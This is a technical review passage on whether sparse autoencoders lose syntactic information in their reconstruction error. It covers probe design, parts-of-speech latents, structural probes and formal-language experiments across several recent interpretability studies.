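Error that persists as SAEs get wider can also come from the shape of the activations. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error falls with width and compared this with the activations' intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they vary locally) and curvature (how far they depart from a flat surface).

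Curvature was the best single predictor of how quickly the error fell. In the 9B model, it explained 87% of the variation across held-out layers. Geometry also predicted this rate better than depth alone in held-out blocks of neighbouring layers. But most layers had SAEs of only two widths, and curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models.

Zaher and colleagues separated the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature using 150 artificial surfaces of 4 to 16 dimensions. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as SAE width increased, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width they trained. SAEs with 32 active latents reconstructed the completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

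The tree construction described earlier lies in a flat subspace, so curvature gives no reason to expect an SAE to lose it. The experiment doesn't cover the difficult case for syntax, though, because every flat surface had fewer dimensions than there were active latents. Reconstruction error in Gemma 2 9B peaks in the middle layers, and structural probes on BERT-base also do best near the middle. This is weak evidence that SAEs lose syntax, because intrinsic dimension peaks there too.

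### When explained variance misleads

A high explained-variance score can hide a large loss. In many models, a few coordinates take very large values on certain tokens, often the first in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction scores very well overall, however poorly it reconstructs the rest. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Distances in a syntax tree need dozens of dimensions, so nearly all of that information would have to lie outside the dominant direction, where reconstruction is poor.

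This problem hardly affects the Engels results. FVU outside the dominant direction is typically 2–5% higher than total FVU in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but about twice total FVU in the newer Gemma Scope 2.

Massive activations can also use up the active latents that a dense signal would need. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were partly aligned with the dominant direction.

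A small grammatical test by Delisle and Tan shows how this can mislead a search for syntax. They ranked latents by how much removing each one raised the model's loss, chose five from the top 50, and changed their values to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". The test counted as a success only if the preference changed when the subject's number changed, but not when another noun changed. The success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Using the same SAEs but excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking raised it to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. The initial failure could have been mistaken for evidence that number information was in the error, but some of it was in latents that the first ranking had missed. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was 64–65% with either ranking.

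Even without a dominant direction, explained variance doesn't identify which features an SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The paper also concludes that training for reconstruction favours the most frequent features. If grammatical relations are sparse features, that bias should help SAEs learn them, because subjects and objects are much more common than most topics.

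### Error orthogonal to the next prediction

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the error's direction with the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases the log-probability of the correct next token. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on web text, the error's average absolute cosine with this gradient was 0.010, below the 0.018 expected for random vectors, while the reconstruction's was 0.042.

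This result is specific to ScopeSAE, so it may not mean that SAE error in general contains little that the model uses. For each token, ScopeSAE selects whichever of layers 3 to 11 most influences the prediction, and it trains a single SAE on this mixture of layers. Its reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20, whereas those of an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10, so the two kinds of error may differ considerably.

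The orthogonal part of the error also affects the loss. Adding it back to ScopeSAE's reconstructions raised the loss from 3.78 to 4.11. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and the error is too large for that approximation to be reliable.

This gradient concerns only the next token, which is a further difficulty for syntax. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the model needs the grammatical number of "chef" to predict "was" several words later, but the gradient at "chef" measures what helps to predict "who". An error could be orthogonal to that gradient and still contain the subject's number.

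None of these measurements uses grammatical labels, so they can't show that any part of the error is syntactic. To connect Engels and colleagues' regression to syntax, one could train a structural probe on raw activations and apply its matrix B to the predicted error bx. If Bb were close to B, almost the whole syntactic subspace would end up in the error. If Bb were close to 0.1B, about nine-tenths of each syntactic coordinate would remain in the linear part of the reconstruction.

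## Probing activations, reconstructions and errors for grammatical labels

Probes trained on grammatical labels can test directly whether the error contains grammatical information. The full test needs a corpus in which annotators have labeled every word with its part of speech, such as noun, verb or determiner. At one layer of the model, each word has four vectors: the activation x, the SAE's code z, the reconstruction x̂ and the error e. Researchers train the same type of linear classifier on each kind of vector and score it on new sentences. The difference between the scores on x and x̂ measures how much grammatical information the reconstruction has lost, and the score on e helps show whether that information is in the error.

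Most published studies have trained probes only on x and z, because they were designed to test whether an SAE's latents are useful or interpretable. Their results provide only indirect evidence about the error.

### How to read the scores on x̂ and e

If a probe on the activation x predicts a label reliably, probes on the reconstruction and the error can each score high or low, which gives four outcomes. A low score is no better than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common label.

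| Score on x̂ | Score on e | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The reconstruction has kept the label. |
| High | High | Both vectors contain it, for instance because the SAE shrank a coordinate. |
| Low | High | The label has gone into the error. |
| Low | Low | The label is readable only from the sum x̂ + e. |

A badly behaved encoder could produce the last outcome. Let a coordinate a be +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. If the reconstruction contains 0.5a + r, where r is a large number that varies unpredictably from token to token, then the error contains 0.5a − r. A probe could learn little about number from either vector alone, although their sum is exactly a. The nonlinear part of the error that Engels and colleagues isolated cancels against the reconstruction in this way.

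Because of the second outcome, a high score on e does not by itself show that x̂ has lost information. The part of the error that Engels and colleagues could predict linearly from x may contain a faint copy of every coordinate, and a probe with enough training examples can amplify that copy to detect nouns, topics or anything else that x contains.

Models also tend to represent a grammatical property more than once. The plural number of "dogs" may be present in a direction for that word, in one for plural nouns generally, and in one for the word "these" before it. An SAE could drop one of these directions and keep the others. The error would then contain grammatical information, but a probe on x̂ would lose no accuracy. To measure what e adds, one can train one probe on x̂ and another on x̂ and e concatenated. If the second probe scores no higher, e adds nothing that a linear probe can use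 to predict that label.

### Why a probe on the code is a different test

A probe on x̂ with weights w computes

w·x̂ = (W_decᵀw)·z + w·b_pre

which is also a linear function of z. A linear probe on the code can therefore match any linear probe on the reconstruction, given enough training data.

The reverse is false. Each opposed pair of latents described earlier represents a coordinate a. The reconstruction x̂ contains the difference between the pair's values, which is a. A linear probe on the code z can also add the values, which gives the absolute value of a. So a linear probe on z can find a label that depends on whether a is far from zero in either direction, but a linear probe on x̂ can't.

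A high probe score on the code z can overstate what is linearly readable from the reconstruction x̂. A low score can understate it, because researchers usually give the probe only a few of the code's entries, and information about a label may be spread across many more.

### Frozen and refitted probes

There are also two ways to score x̂ and e. A frozen probe is trained on x and then applied unchanged to x̂ and e, while a refitted probe is trained separately on each kind of vector. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same SAE.

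Suppose one coordinate of x is 3 on nouns and 1 on all other words. A probe trained on x places its threshold at 2. If the SAE halves the coordinate, its value in the reconstruction is 1.5 on nouns and 0.5 on other words. The frozen probe then classifies no words as nouns, while a refitted probe moves its threshold to 1 and classifies every word correctly. The error has the same values as the reconstruction, so a refitted probe on e is perfect too. Comparing the frozen probe on x̂ with the refitted probe on e would suggest that the SAE had moved the whole noun signal into the error, when it had only made the signal smaller.

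The AUC helps to detect this. For a noun probe, it is the chance that the probe gives a random noun a higher value than a random word that isn't a noun. Halving every value doesn't change their order, so the frozen probe's AUC would still be 100%.

Refitted probes have the opposite weakness, because they can switch to a different cue. For example, "drink" is a verb in "I drink coffee" and a noun in "I want a drink". If the SAE removed all the contextual information in x but kept the identity of the word, a refitted probe could tag each word with its most common part of speech and still be right most of the time. The overall score would fall by only a few points, even though the contextual information was gone. Scoring only the words that can have more than one tag would reveal the loss.

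The frozen probe is somewhat more like the model's later layers, which also apply fixed weights that were trained on x and aren't adjusted for a reconstruction. But those layers don't necessarily use the same direction as the probe, and many models rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer, which would undo uniform shrinkage. A refitted probe is the better test of whether x̂ contains the information at all.

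### When the training method favours the error

Some 2025 experiments showed that differences in vector length can distort even refitted probes. The researchers trained linear probes on x, x̂ and e, using short statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine". The labels included who was speaking and whether the statement was true. They also tested combinations of two labels, such as whether exactly one of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement is true" holds. They expected to find these combinations in the error, because an SAE would have little reason to learn them.

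Probes on e did find the combinations more accurately than probes on x̂, although the scores on x̂ were also very high. But probes on e were also the most accurate on the simple labels, even compared with probes on x. This is possible because the error is not a linear function of x, but it was suspicious, since there is no obvious reason why arbitrary properties of a sentence should be easiest to find in the error.

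The likely cause was the training method. The researchers had trained the probes with AdamW, a common optimiser for neural networks, at its default settings. Its results seemed to depend on the length of the input vectors, and the errors were only about half as long as the activations or reconstructions. On a broader set of labels, probes trained with AdamW also did better on the error than on the other vectors. When the researchers switched to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, accuracy on these labels rose for every kind of vector, and probes on x did best.

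They therefore regard the earlier results as unreliable. Their labels for the city statements concerned speaker and truth rather than sentence structure, so the experiments would provide little evidence about syntax even without this problem. The experiments do show that comparing x, x̂ and e requires separate tuning for each kind of vector, or scaling the inputs to the same size first.

The researchers also tried to push the model toward answering "True" by adding to its activations the direction that a truth probe had learned. The direction from the probe on e had a weaker effect, which is another reason for caution.

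### A signal that SAEs do push into the error

Fine-tuning data provides a clearer case of information moving into the error. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* studies membership inference, in which a classifier tries to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The paper splits each activation into the reconstruction x̂ and the error e, and trains a separate classifier on each.

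In controlled experiments on Pythia, a family of open models, detection was weaker on the reconstruction than on the original activation, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of what was missing. Detection was also better on the error than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, across six model architectures. Vector length, document length and the words in the documents did not explain the difference, and neither did chance, which the study tested by shuffling the labels.

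This is close to the third outcome in the table, so real SAEs can lose a signal from x̂ that a probe can still recover from e. The implications for grammar are less clear. An SAE is unlikely to learn a latent for whether a model has been fine-tuned on a particular document, because that latent would reduce reconstruction error on very little ordinary text. Nouns and verbs occur in nearly every sentence, so a grammatical signal in the error would need a different explanation, such as the shortage of active latents discussed earlier.

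### Parts of speech in the latents of Llama-3-8B

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed grammatical study of an SAE's code. It uses GUM, an English corpus of 252,284 tokens from academic writing, news, social media and other genres. Annotators tagged every word with one of 17 parts of speech. The activations came from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, near the end of the model, and the SAE has 131,072 latents.

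For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the code to separate words with that tag from all others. They ranked the latents by how strongly each one counted in favour of the tag, then took them from the top until at least one was active on 95% of the words with that tag. Each tag needed between a handful and a few dozen latents. Pooling the groups gave 498 latents, about an eighth as many as the 4,096 coordinates in a raw activation. A single classifier then used only these latents to choose among all 17 tags.

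The scores below are accuracy and macro F1. A tag's F1 combines the share of that tag's words that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses of that tag that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores over the tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
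| Word embeddings, layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents, layer 30, with random labels | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Bondielli and colleagues say the latents perform comparably to the raw activations, with about an eighth as many features. But the probe on the latents scores the same as the probe on word embeddings, which suggests a less favourable reading. An embedding is the vector that the model looks up for a token before any layer has processed the sentence, so it contains nothing about context. Raw activations at layer 30 score four points higher than either in accuracy and six points higher in macro F1, presumably because they contain information about the rest of the sentence.

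Those missing points are the closest thing in this study to a measured loss of grammatical information. The missing information may be in the error or in latents outside the 498, although Bondielli and colleagues report that the selected latents do about as well as the full code. A classifier with 130,000 inputs could also fail to make good use of information that is there. Even when scores are equal, the mistakes may differ, since the latents could contain some information about context and have lost some about individual words. A probe on x̂ would separate most of these explanations, but Bondielli and colleagues did not train one on x̂ or e.

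### What the random labels rule out

The last row of the table comes from a control for memorisation. Bondielli and colleagues gave every distinct word form a random tag, so that "of" might always count as a verb and "table" always as a pronoun. A probe that simply memorised which tag goes with which word would do as well on these labels as on the real ones. It reached an accuracy of only 0.54. (The text of the paper gives the macro F1 of the real probe as 0.97, but this appears to be a misprint. The gap of 34 to 37 points that it reports implies 0.79, and its table of results has 0.78.)

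The control shows that the probe does more than learn a list of words, but not that it uses the surrounding sentence. Real parts of speech, unlike random tags, group similar words together, such as those ending in "-ly" or those that name objects. A probe can learn these similarities from isolated words, which is why word embeddings can score 0.88 on the real tags without any context.

Results from other layers fit this explanation. Bondielli and colleagues repeated the selection at layers 2 and 15, using the SAE trained on each layer. Macro F1 was 0.77 at layer 2, 0.79 at layer 15 and 0.81 at layer 30. The 0.81 comes from a different data split than the 0.78 in the table. The latents already contain most of their information about word class after a few layers, when the model can have computed little of the sentence's structure.

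The compact classifier scored lower on tags that depend more on the rest of the sentence. Its F1 was 0.94 for determiners and 0.90 for both nouns and verbs, but 0.75 for subordinating conjunctions. Words such as "after" and "since" are conjunctions when a clause follows and prepositions when only a noun phrase does. Some of this difficulty must come from the model, because Llama processes text from left to right and its activations at "after" can't depend on the words that follow. Without separate scores for each tag on the raw activations, we can't tell how much the SAE adds to the difficulty.

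### Groups of latents instead of a "noun" latent

In the same experiments, determiners, coordinating conjunctions and punctuation each had one dictionary latent with a far larger weight than the rest, while adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns had no dominant latent. Covering nouns took 34 latents and covering proper nouns took 60, compared with 16 for prepositions.

Bondielli and colleagues caution against reading these numbers as degrees of abstraction. A category with few word forms needs few latents, even if each latent responds to a single word. The determiner group behaved identically across simple test sentences where the determiner was always "the", and varied only when the sentences also used "a" and "an" or left the determiner out.

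The groups also respond to many words outside their category. On new text, most groups were active on about 95% or more of their own tag's words. But Bondielli and colleagues' distinctiveness score averaged 0.27, where 1 would mean that only a tag's own group was active on its words and 0.06 would mean that all the groups were equally active on them. When they treated any active latent as a prediction in their simple test sentences, they found 94% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the predictions were right.

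Some latents that looked grammatical were responding to the start of the text, which was always a pronoun in these sentences. In "I saw the cute cat", several latents in the pronoun group were active on "I". When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of the sentence, those latents were active on the new first token instead.

For word classes, then, the evidence favours a reconstruction that keeps most of the information but spreads it over groups of latents. This is a weaker test of the slot argument than it may seem, because each part of speech is fairly sparse. In GUM's training data, nouns make up 17% of tokens, determiners 8% and subordinating conjunctions under 2%. Every word has a tag, so the tags are dense as a set, but a latent for determiners would be inactive on more than 90% of tokens. An SAE can therefore represent word classes with the kind of latents it learns easily, but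 this doesn't show that it can represent positions in a tree, which are a denser signal.

### Are SAEs biased toward syntax?

The hypothesis that SAEs lose syntax conflicts with a common complaint about them. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that SAEs learn too much syntax and too little meaning. They cite a latent from a Gemma 2 2B SAE that responds to "The" at the start of a sentence. They also list more than 50 latents, from another public SAE for the same model, whose descriptions mention "the".

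They argue that this happens because meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar changes from word to word, and ordinary SAEs treat every token separately. They therefore reserve a fifth of the dictionary for slowly changing features and add a loss term that encourages those latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. The other latents reconstruct what remains.

Probes trained on the last 20 tokens of exam questions tested what each kind of SAE had learned. They predicted the question's subject area, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech, as labeled by an automatic tagger. The probes used the best 1, 5, 10 or 20 latents, or all of them, and were compared with probes on raw activations. Temporal SAEs did much better than ordinary ones on subject area and question, and about equally well on part of speech.

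Changing the training affected the three labels differently. The figures below show the change in score relative to the standard temporal SAE, for Pythia-160m with probes on five latents.

| Change to the training | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token instead of the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Reserve half of the dictionary for slow features | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
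| Replace the contrastive term with a simple smoothness penalty | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The part-of-speech score can therefore fall by ten points when training more strongly favors representing something else. The drop could mean that less grammatical information reaches the reconstruction. Because these probes use z and not x̂, it could equally mean that the information is now spread over more than five latents.

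The findings disagree less than the word "syntax" suggests, because in this study it means properties of single tokens, such as being a plural noun, a full stop or a capitalised first word, while the structural probe concerns relations between words that may be far apart. An SAE could have 50 latents for "the" and still fail to represent which noun each "the" belongs to. The ordinary SAEs in the study kept only about 20 latents active per token and left about a quarter of the variance of Gemma's activations in the error, so such a failure was quite possible.

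### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If SAEs lose much useful information, probes on their latents should do worse than probes on raw activations across many tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, most of them about facts, topics or sentiment. Their main experiments used the activation at the last token of each text, taken from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

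For the SAE probes, they selected the latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to 16 or 128 of them. They compared these probes with five standard methods on the raw activations. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on a separate test set. They picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no advantage on average when there were few training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other.

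Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered data, including a harder version of a task that involved classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Across the eight tasks, SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

Neither result shows that the missing information is in the error. A probe on 128 latents leaves out most of the dictionary, so it can do worse than a probe on x even when x̂ contains all the information in x. The effect of the SAE's settings is more informative. Probes did better with higher-L0 SAEs, while width made relatively little difference. The slot argument predicts this pattern for dense signals, but most of the 113 labels aren't dense, so the pattern isn't specific to dense signals.

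A probe may also select latents that have no real connection with the label. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the eight latents with the largest differences included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Dropping the irrelevant latents improved the AUC by 0.024 on texts in another language.

### What a random dictionary can do

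With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any label by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measures how well latents can match by chance, using baseline SAEs in which one part stays at or near its random starting values throughout training. In the first baseline, the latents' directions stay fixed at random vectors and only the encoder learns. In the second, the encoder's weights are fixed and the directions learn. In the third, the directions can move only slightly from where they started.

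The probes used a single latent to identify professions, product categories, sentiment, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Trained SAEs averaged 0.72 accuracy and the best random baseline 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The gap between trained and random versions ranged from almost nothing to 0.07, depending on the type of SAE and its L0.

The reconstructions differed much more. At an L0 of 160, a fully trained SAE of one type explained 85% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, while the version with random directions explained 58%. The error was therefore 42% of the variance instead of 15%, yet the probing scores hardly changed. Probing scores on latents can stay the same even when the error is much larger, because the encoder computes the latents from x, not from x̂.

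None of these labels is grammatical, but Bondielli and colleagues' method has the same weakness. When they replaced their 498 selected latents with random ones from the same dictionary, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.24. This confirms that the selection mattered, but it doesn't show that training the dictionary mattered. A random dictionary would also contain some latents that happen to match each part of speech, and the same selection would find them. The appropriate comparison is to train an SAE with fixed random directions on layer 30 and repeat the whole procedure.

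If the random dictionary did equally well, the latents would still contain part-of-speech information, but the result would undermine the claim that the SAE has learned latents for parts of speech. The comparison between x and x̂ matters more for determining whether the reconstruction contains this information.

That comparison would take little compute for parts of speech. Bondielli and colleagues have released the latent values for the words in GUM, and the SAE is public, so anyone can compute x̂ for these words. Computing the error also requires the original activations, which took about 0.16 GPU-hours per layer to extract and encode. GUM also records the head of every word and its grammatical relation to that head, so researchers could use the same vectors to test for dependency trees.

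## Tests of whether tree structure survives reconstruction

A reconstruction that preserves every part-of-speech tag can still lose the dependency tree. "She ate pizza with olives" and "She ate pizza with friends" have the same tags in the same order, but "olives" depends on "pizza" and "friends" depends on "ate". A test of tree structure therefore has to compare the vectors of different words in the same sentence.

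### How reconstruction changes distances

The structural probe's predicted distance between words i and j is the sum of a reconstruction term, ‖B(x̂_i − x̂_j)‖², an error term, ‖B(e_i − e_j)‖², and a cross term, 2 B(x̂_i − x̂_j) · B(e_i − e_j). The cross term is positive when the two mapped differences point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. An error of any size cancels out if it is the same at both words, but even a small error can change the tree if it differs between words in the directions that B uses.

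In "the keys to the cabinet open", "keys" depends on "open" as its subject, and "cabinet" depends on "keys", according to Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. Suppose a probe recovers the three distances between these words exactly from the activations, but gets 1.3, 0.9 and 1.1 from the reconstructions. The other two terms must then make up the difference. The table shows one way they could, using made-up two-dimensional vectors.

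| Pair | From x | From x̂ | From e | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys–open | 1 | 1.30 | 0.02 | −0.32 |
| keys–cabinet | 1 | 0.90 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| cabinet–open | 2 | 1.10 | 0.15 | +0.75 |

The spanning tree built from the reconstructions links "keys" to "cabinet" and "cabinet" to "open", as if the cabinet were opening. The UUAS for these three words falls from 2/2 to 1/2. The tree built from the error also scores 1/2, because its two shortest distances link "open" to both nouns. The reconstruction makes "cabinet" and "open" too close by 0.9, and 0.75 of that is in the cross term, which a probe on only the reconstruction or only the error can't measure.

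UUAS also does not depend on the overall scale of the distances. In the earlier example of an SAE that shrinks every activation by a tenth, the three terms make up 81%, 1% and 18% of every distance, yet a frozen probe builds the same tree from x, x̂ and e. Averaging each term over pairs of words at each tree distance would be more informative than UUAS.

### What the probe gets wrong on raw activations

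The example assumes that the probe parses the sentence correctly before reconstruction, which is often untrue. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on ordinary text and 80,000 generated sentences. When one prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe's parses were more often wrong than right, because it tended to link the verb to both nouns. A wrong tree from x̂ therefore counts against the SAE only if the same kind of probe finds the right tree from x.

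The probes were much less accurate when linked words were farther apart in the text. When adverbs put a subject and its verb three words apart, accuracy on that link fell by about 0.4. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. For words at depth ten, the trained probes did about as well as distances between activations measured without a probe. The predictability of the words made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training data is partly responsible, since most dependencies in it link neighbouring words.

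The polar probe also did worse when the noun next to the verb had the same number as the subject, as in "the key to the cabinet". This suggests that the probe uses number agreement as a cue for which words belong together. If so, an SAE that lost only grammatical number could lower the UUAS, which would look like a loss of tree structure.

Probes recover some syntactic relations much more easily than others. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each of 42 relation types separately in BERT-base and repeated the analysis on four other models. Probes did best on relations with fairly fixed wording, such as the passive auxiliary "was" in "was eaten". They did worst on relations between clauses, such as the link between "left" and "rained" in "she left because it rained". Frequency doesn't explain the gap, because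 adverbial clauses like this one are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries.

Three properties of a relation predicted 74% of the variation in the share of links recovered in BERT-base: the average distance between the linked words, the spread of that distance, and the diversity of the head words. Diversity was measured as an entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. Each extra bit of diversity lowered the share of recovered links by about eight percentage points.

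An overall UUAS can hide the loss of particular relations. If a relation makes up 1% of all links, an SAE could remove all information about it and lower the UUAS by at most one point. Long links between clauses would likely be lost if the syntactic signal is weak, but the probe recovers so few of them from raw activations that their recovery rate could not fall much further.

A low score can also mean that the tree is still present in a form that this probe can't use. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a more traditional parser that has the same small set of parameters. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, including English, where the difference was 11.1 points. Reconstruction might distort squared distances without removing the information a parser needs, so a fair test would fit both the probe and the parser.

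### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have fitted a structural or polar probe to an SAE's reconstructions and errors. Doing so would require a treebank, a language model with public SAEs, and the layer at which the probe does best on raw activations. Researchers would average the activation x, the reconstruction x̂ and the error e over each word's tokens, then fit a separate probe of the same rank to each. They would also apply the probe trained on x to x̂ and e, and measure the cross term.

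The differences between probe scores on x and x̂ could be small. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports peak UUAS values of 0.56 to 0.67 for 13 probes on raw activations, tested on the English Web Treebank. In Hewitt and Manning's original experiments, a baseline that joins each word to the next scored 0.49. That figure is for another corpus, but if the baseline were similar here, the probes would be only 7 to 18 points above it. A five-point drop from x to x̂ would then be a large share of what the probe had learned. Each probe would need several training runs to distinguish such a drop from chance. Vigneaux and colleagues note that they didn't do this for their own probes.

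Four comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Another token's error.** Subtract from each activation the error of a randomly chosen token. This adds disturbance of a realistic size and direction that has nothing to do with the word. If x̂ scores below this version, the SAE has removed tree information selectively.
- **Word meaning.** Fit a probe for something other than syntax to the same vectors. If it loses as much accuracy from x to x̂ as the structural probe does, the loss isn't specific to trees.
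- **Nonsense words.** Replace the content words with invented ones such as "the wugs to the dax". Earlier work that Diego-Simón and colleagues cite found that syntactic probes don't generalise well to such sentences, so some of a probe's score on x̂ may come from word meaning.
- **Few latents.** Rebuild x̂ from only the 10, 50 or 200 latents that help the probe most. If the tree appears only when nearly all latents are included, it is in the reconstruction but scattered.

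Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) already trained a suitable probe for word meaning in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. It predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They used only pairs with the same part of speech, so that the probe couldn't succeed by separating nouns from verbs. They tested it on 500 words, each in ten different sentences. After the probe's mapping, each word's vectors were nearly identical across the ten sentences, so the probe had removed almost everything that depends on context.

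Tests should also report results separately by syntactic relation and by distance in the text. They should include SAEs at several values of L0, because a poor score on x̂ from a single SAE might reflect that SAE's unusual sparsity.

### Parser decisions traced to latents

The nearest published evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, making "the bill" the object of "signed", or with "was", making "the bill" the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the SAE latents that influence this choice in Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B.

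They estimated each latent's effect by multiplying its value by the average slope of the model's preference as that value rises from zero. In Pythia-70m, 65 latents passed their threshold for sentences like the one above, and 155 passed for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" can be an object or the subject of a new clause. Most responded to one specific word each, but in the later layers some responded to subjects, some to objects and some to the ends of subordinate clauses.

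These later latents encode more than part of speech, since "bill" is a noun in both readings. Raising the subject latents, switching off the object latents and changing the clause latents made Pythia-70m prefer "was" to the comma. Changing the same number of random latents had no effect. The result held on about 15,900 further sentences. So the latents, and therefore the reconstruction, contain at least some information about relations between words.

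The selected latents alone reproduce the model's preference poorly. Their faithfulness, the share of that preference they reproduce, was 0.20 for the "knew" sentences and 3.48 for the "signed" ones. In the second case the preference was more than three times as strong as in the full model, probably because latents favouring the other reading were missing. Faithfulness came close to 1 only with many hundreds of latents in Pythia-70m and more than a thousand in Gemma 2 2B. This fits the hypothesis that syntax is scattered, although many of those latents may only identify words.

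Hanna and Mueller also trained a probe to predict parser decisions from Pythia-70m's raw activations. The probe is a small nonlinear network, unlike Hewitt and Manning's linear probe. It takes the vectors of two words and predicts whether one depends on the other, and in which direction. They applied the same attribution method to the probe to find the latents that most influenced its predictions, then measured what share of the circuit's latents were among them. That share was 0.6–0.8 in the embeddings and 0.35–0.45 in layers 3 and 4, compared with almost zero for random latents.

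The overlap in the embeddings is weak evidence about trees, because the latents there mostly detect single words. Layers 3 and 4 are more relevant because they contain the subject and object latents. But the overlap compares only the rankings of latents, not how much they contribute to the probe's decision. The same latents could top both rankings even if the error accounted for 80% of the decision. The same method could measure the error's share by multiplying the error e by the average slope of the probe's output, but Hanna and Mueller report results only for the latents.

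### Languages with a known grammar

In natural language, nobody knows exactly which grammatical variables a model computes. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on three artificial languages:

- Dyck-2, which consists of correctly matched brackets of two types, such as "( [ ] )".
- Arithmetic expressions in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its operands.
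- A small fragment of English with only subject–verb–object sentences.

Each transformer had two blocks and 128-dimensional activations, and more than 99% of the strings it generated were valid. The SAEs had 128 to 1,024 latents and were trained on the output of the first block.

TopK SAEs learned latents for several of the variables that define these grammars. One Dyck-2 latent was active only when the number of unclosed brackets was above a threshold. Another took matching values on an opening bracket and the bracket that closed it. For prefix expressions, one latent was active exactly when the string needed one more expression. The English SAEs had a latent for each part of speech.

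Menon and colleagues then replaced the activations with reconstructions, discarding the error, and measured how often the model still generated valid strings. The table shows averages over all widths and sparsity settings, for SAEs without normalisation.

| Language | TopK | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 49.3% | 0.01% |
| Prefix expressions | 99.9% | 33.3% |
| English fragment | 92.5% | 0.3% |

The reconstruction therefore often lacked something the model needs to produce valid strings. The averages include very sparse and very narrow SAEs, so they don't describe the best available ones. Scores also depended heavily on technical choices, and TopK scores fell below 0.5% in all three languages when Menon and colleagues normalised both the input and the reconstruction.

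The difference between Dyck-2 and prefix expressions is harder to explain by density alone. Both require information at every token, but a valid prefix expression needs only a count of the expressions still to come. A valid Dyck-2 string also needs the type and order of every unclosed bracket. TopK SAEs kept the count but often failed on the nested structure, which is the more tree-like of the two. This suggests that reconstruction may lose tree structure, but the measure is strict, since one wrong bracket makes a whole string invalid. Menon and colleagues didn't probe the error for what it contained.

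The identified latents had no visible effect on what the models generated. Setting the "one more expression" latent to zero, or to its largest positive or negative value, left the number of generated expressions unchanged. These runs excluded the reconstruction error, so it can't have supplied the count. Other latents may contain the count, or the second block may recompute it from the earlier tokens. Either possibility makes finding a latent for a grammatical variable weaker evidence of how the model represents that variable.

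### Binding words to roles

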